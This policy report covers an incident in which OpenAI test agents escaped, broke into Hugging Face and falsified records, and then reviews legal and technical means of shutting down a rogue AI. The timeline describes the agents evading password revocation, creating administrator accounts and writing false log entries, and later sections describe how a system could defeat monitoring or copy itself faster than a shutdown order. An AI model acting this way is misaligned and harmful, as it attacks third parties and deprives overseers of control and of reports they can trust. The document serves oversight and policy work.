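- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm about the agents. Staff on call investigated and advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** After a crash, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They disconnected it, and tests resumed two days later.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the public internet by another route.
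- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.
- **19–20 July:** A new alarm led OpenAI to evidence that its agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face and stopped the tests.
- **25 July:** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.
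- **29 July:** It shut down one more version from the same family, which it had found after reporting the rest shut down.

OpenAI therefore missed two chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Staff who investigated the June alarm saw that the agents were communicating, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not understand how much this mattered. The company would have lost little by ending a test.

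Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the intruders with its own AI-assisted monitoring, removed them and told law enforcement. The FBI heard about the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Luck may also have helped, as many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why.

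Hugging Face's investigators also had trouble using AI to analyse records of the attack. Safety filters on leading commercial models could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests, so the company ran a Chinese model on its own computers instead. A government could prevent this problem cheaply by arranging access for emergency responders in advance.

On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). California sued the company in November. No public body had a standing right to investigate like the one crash investigators have. The METR team spent six days at OpenAI by invitation, but OpenAI set the dates the team could examine and excluded the company's own response from the review. The account of who at OpenAI noticed what, and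 when, therefore relies mainly on what the company said.

A government also cannot stop an incident that nobody reports. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki. The company apparently knew for months before it became public. In a third case, agents escaped during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute.

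### Six steps, from monitoring to cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), examines what American authorities could do if a company failed to stop its own AI system. It sets out six steps, each more disruptive than the last.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
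| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords | Developer, cloud provider | It has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to cut it off | Internet carriers and exchanges, data-centre operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
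| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the machines running, or the system uses computers abroad |

OpenAI needed only the first three steps in July, because the agents' models were running on its own machines. The second step failed once. The company cancelled the agents' passwords on 5 July, but the agents were online again three days later.

The six steps may not fail independently. If the first five did, and each had a one-in-five chance of failing, all five would fail in about one in 3,000 emergencies. But a capable system could make them fail together by deceiving the people in charge or giving them false records. If it had a 10 percent chance of fooling everyone, the chance of all five failing would be at least one in ten. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 percent of the agents' records they checked. The false entries were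 all small, but they show that investigators cannot assume such records are accurate.

Colgan and colleagues think the sixth step would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable machines. In their example, a mid-sized company licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the company false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent, and nobody has a full list of the accounts it has opened.

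In this example, the company's staff and the data-centre operator could still turn off the machines within minutes. The government would first have to convince them that something was wrong while their own screens showed nothing unusual. A power to cut electricity matters if they refuse, cannot be reached, or take days to persuade.

### What American law allows

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. Several existing laws come close to allowing this, but Congress and regulators wrote them for other purposes.

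| Power | What it permits | How fast | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary court order | A judge can order a person or company to stop something, for up to 14 days at first | Hours, if harm is imminent | The government needs a legal claim, evidence and someone to serve with the order |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president can block dealings in property with a foreign interest | Same day | The threat must come substantially from abroad |
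| Communications Act, section 706 | The president can close or take over wire communications | Same day | The president must first proclaim war or a threat of war |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | The energy secretary can order companies to generate and deliver electricity | Hours or days | It is meant to keep power flowing, and does not clearly allow cutting off a customer |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | The energy secretary can order measures to protect the grid, for 15 days at a time | Hours, after the president declares a grid emergency | An AI that attacks hospitals but not the grid may not qualify |
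| Export controls | The Commerce Department can require a licence before foreigners use a model | Same day | It depends on the company to obey |

Courts are the most realistic route, according to Colgan and colleagues. In a useful precedent from 2011, a federal judge let the Justice Department take over the servers behind Coreflood, malicious software that had infected about two million computers, and send infected American machines a command to stop running it. But investigators had already found the servers, and Coreflood could not adapt to evade the order. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent might copy itself elsewhere while officials were still in court.

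The closest the US government has come to shutting down a frontier model is the export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's blog describes the order as a secret letter sent without warning. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic took both models offline the same day. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The Commerce Department withdrew the order after 18 days.

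This weakens the claim that the government cannot act quickly, at least when a company is willing to obey. Lawyers still disagree about whether an AI model's reply to someone abroad counts as an export, but Anthropic complied without waiting for a court to decide. The order would have been useless against the escaped agent in the Brown example, because it only restricted who could use the models, and an escaped agent can keep running without customers unless someone turns off the machines it runs on.

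Officials might also act first and defend themselves in court later. Police can enter a building without a warrant to prevent imminent death or serious injury, though it is unclear whether this power would let them switch off a data centre. Colgan and colleagues accept that legal obstacles might quickly disappear if civilisation were at stake. They are concerned about a less obvious emergency, in which a utility's lawyers have time to ask who will pay if the government is wrong.

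### Why cutting the power might not work

Data centres have batteries and generators so that a power cut does not stop them. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost the grid. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line made 60 data centres in Northern Virginia switch to their generators at once, taking 1,500 megawatts of demand off the grid, according to Quartz (2026). *Data center shutdowns spark grid stability fears* (2026) reports that about 40 did the same in February 2025. Nobody had ordered these disconnections, but an order to cut the grid supply would have had much the same effect.

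Many data centres store enough diesel to run for at least a day and can have more delivered. Others barely use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) counts 12 projects that would get most of their electricity from their own plants, with a total planned capacity of 10.6 gigawatts. When its gas turbines failed for 24 hours, a small off-grid site in Virginia ran on diesel. An effective order would therefore have to cover generators and fuel deliveries as well as the grid connection, and someone would probably have to enter the building.

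Suddenly disconnecting a data centre is also risky for other electricity users. In July 2026, lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago after one data centre dropped off the grid, 404 Media reported. Grid operators can manage a disconnection better if they know it is coming, so any plan would need to include them.

Officials have to find the building an AI agent is running in before they can cut its power. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one, so the agent could be in many more places than its developer could have used to build it. It could also move if it had access to its own weights and somewhere else to run them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, would take about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If a shutdown order took six hours to carry out, the agent could send 27 copies over that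 connection in the meantime.

There is good reason to cut the network before the electricity, because a system that is running but isolated cannot spread, and investigators can still examine it. Colgan and colleagues concede that a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and order the cut.

### What the EU, Britain and China could order

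The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but national governments would have to shut down any machines still running it. A 2022 EU cybersecurity directive, known as NIS2, requires governments to give their authorities the power to issue binding instructions to cloud and data-centre companies, with deadlines, for preventing or dealing with an incident. This fits an AI emergency better than most of the American laws. However, most governments missed the 2024 deadline for putting the directive into national law, and stopping an agent running in three countries would require three authorities to act.

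Britain has unusually broad emergency powers. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations can allow property to be confiscated or destroyed, and a senior minister can make them alone if the normal procedure would cause serious delay. The Communications Act 2003 also lets a minister have a network or service suspended to protect public safety or national security. Ministers could therefore probably issue a lawful order within hours. But the order would do little about American models running on American machines, which are the ones Britain is most likely to worry about.

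China could probably act fastest. Its Emergency Response Law lets the authorities close sites and ban the use of equipment after an accident, and control an area's electricity supply during a public-security incident. Its Cybersecurity Law lets them restrict network communications in a region with the central government's approval. State-owned companies run the grid and the main telephone networks, so officials would face little resistance. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the government cut off most of the region's internet access for about ten months.

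The same episode shows why other countries are wary of such powers, which governments have often misused in emergencies. Chinese officials also can't respond to an incident until they hear about it, and in 2003 the authorities in Beijing concealed the number of SARS cases. A company or local official who expected to be punished for an escaped model would have a similar reason to keep quiet.

### Last-resort global measures

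If an AI had already spread around the world, no national order could reach every copy. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme responses: disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI to fight the rogue system. In principle, one country could start any of them at short notice.

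An electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and an AI built to hunt another AI would all be poor ways to stop an AI system in an emergency. A pulse from a nuclear explosion would damage hospitals, water supplies and power grids over a huge area, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosion for the start of a war. The pulse could still miss copies of the AI in protected buildings or on the other side of the world. Shutting down the internet would require thousands of network owners to cooperate, and it would cut off emergency responders' own communications. An AI built to hunt another AI would have to be capable and free to act on other people's computers, so its makers could lose control of it too.

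A government could cause a catastrophe in this way and still fail to stop the AI. It might also cause one because it mistook an ordinary cyberattack for a rogue system. These measures make sense only if the alternative is almost certain extinction, and leaders would find it very hard to know that in time.

### Would companies act first?

AI companies control the first three steps, and they can act in minutes without asking a judge. OpenAI is now working on "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). In July, within hours of understanding the problem, OpenAI had stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created.

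It is less certain that companies would recognise an emergency in time. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the same If Anyone Builds It campaign as the book on superintelligence, argues that companies are reluctant to switch off systems that earn money and find reasons to dismiss warning signs. The decision to continue the test on 27 June supports the second point. It is more worrying because the test earned no revenue, and shutting down a product with a billion users would be a much harder decision.

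Even people with clear authority may not be able to enforce a decision. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* cites the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but employees and investors objected, and he was back within five days. An automatic shutdown avoids this kind of pressure, but it needs to have few false alarms, or engineers will be tempted to turn it off.

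Companies are likely to act first in most incidents, and governments should help them do so. But this doesn't cover cases in which a company is fooled, unwilling to act or no longer in control of the machines. DW reported that Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, which would have companies disable or slow the processes that a rogue agent needs. This would strengthen the third step. In the Brown example, however, the developer has no access to the adapted agent, so the law would help only if it also covered the company that adapted it.

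The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory switch would be dangerous. Hackers or a hostile government could try to use one to disable services that hospitals and airports rely on. A switch would be safer if two people at the company had to approve a shutdown, and if officials could order one but not operate the switch themselves.

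### How to find out whether an order would work

An official trying to stop an AI system currently has none of the three advantages that US air traffic controllers had on 11 September 2001. Controllers knew where nearly every aircraft was, could talk to the pilots, and had the authority to direct them. When the Federal Aviation Administration ordered about 4,500 aircraft to land at the nearest airport, the airspace was clear in less than three hours, even though the agency had never given such an order before.

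A law could name one official with the power to order a data centre to isolate particular machines and then switch them off, including their backup power. The order might last 72 hours, and a judge would review it within the first day. Operators would have to keep someone on call who could carry it out. The government would protect operators from lawsuits and compensate customers if the suspicion behind the order proved wrong. A company that licensed a model to others would have to make sure that someone could still stop every adapted version.

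Somani and colleagues recommend that developers regularly rehearse how they would escalate an incident. A test of a shutdown order would also have to involve people outside the developer. A red team could place a harmless program on rented machines in several working data centres, allow it to copy itself within agreed limits, and give its nominal owner false logs. Officials would receive only a vague complaint, like one a hospital might make. They would then have to find the program, obtain a practice order from a judge, and get the machines and generators switched off.

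The most important result would be how long officials took to shut down the last machine after the first complaint, compared with how long the program needed to copy itself. Officials should also count the copies they missed and the innocent customers they disconnected. If they took three days to stop a program that needed 13 minutes to move, the government would know it could not rely on a shutdown order. An order would probably work against a system like the one in the Brown example if officials isolated every copy within minutes, though a more capable AI might notice the search and hide.
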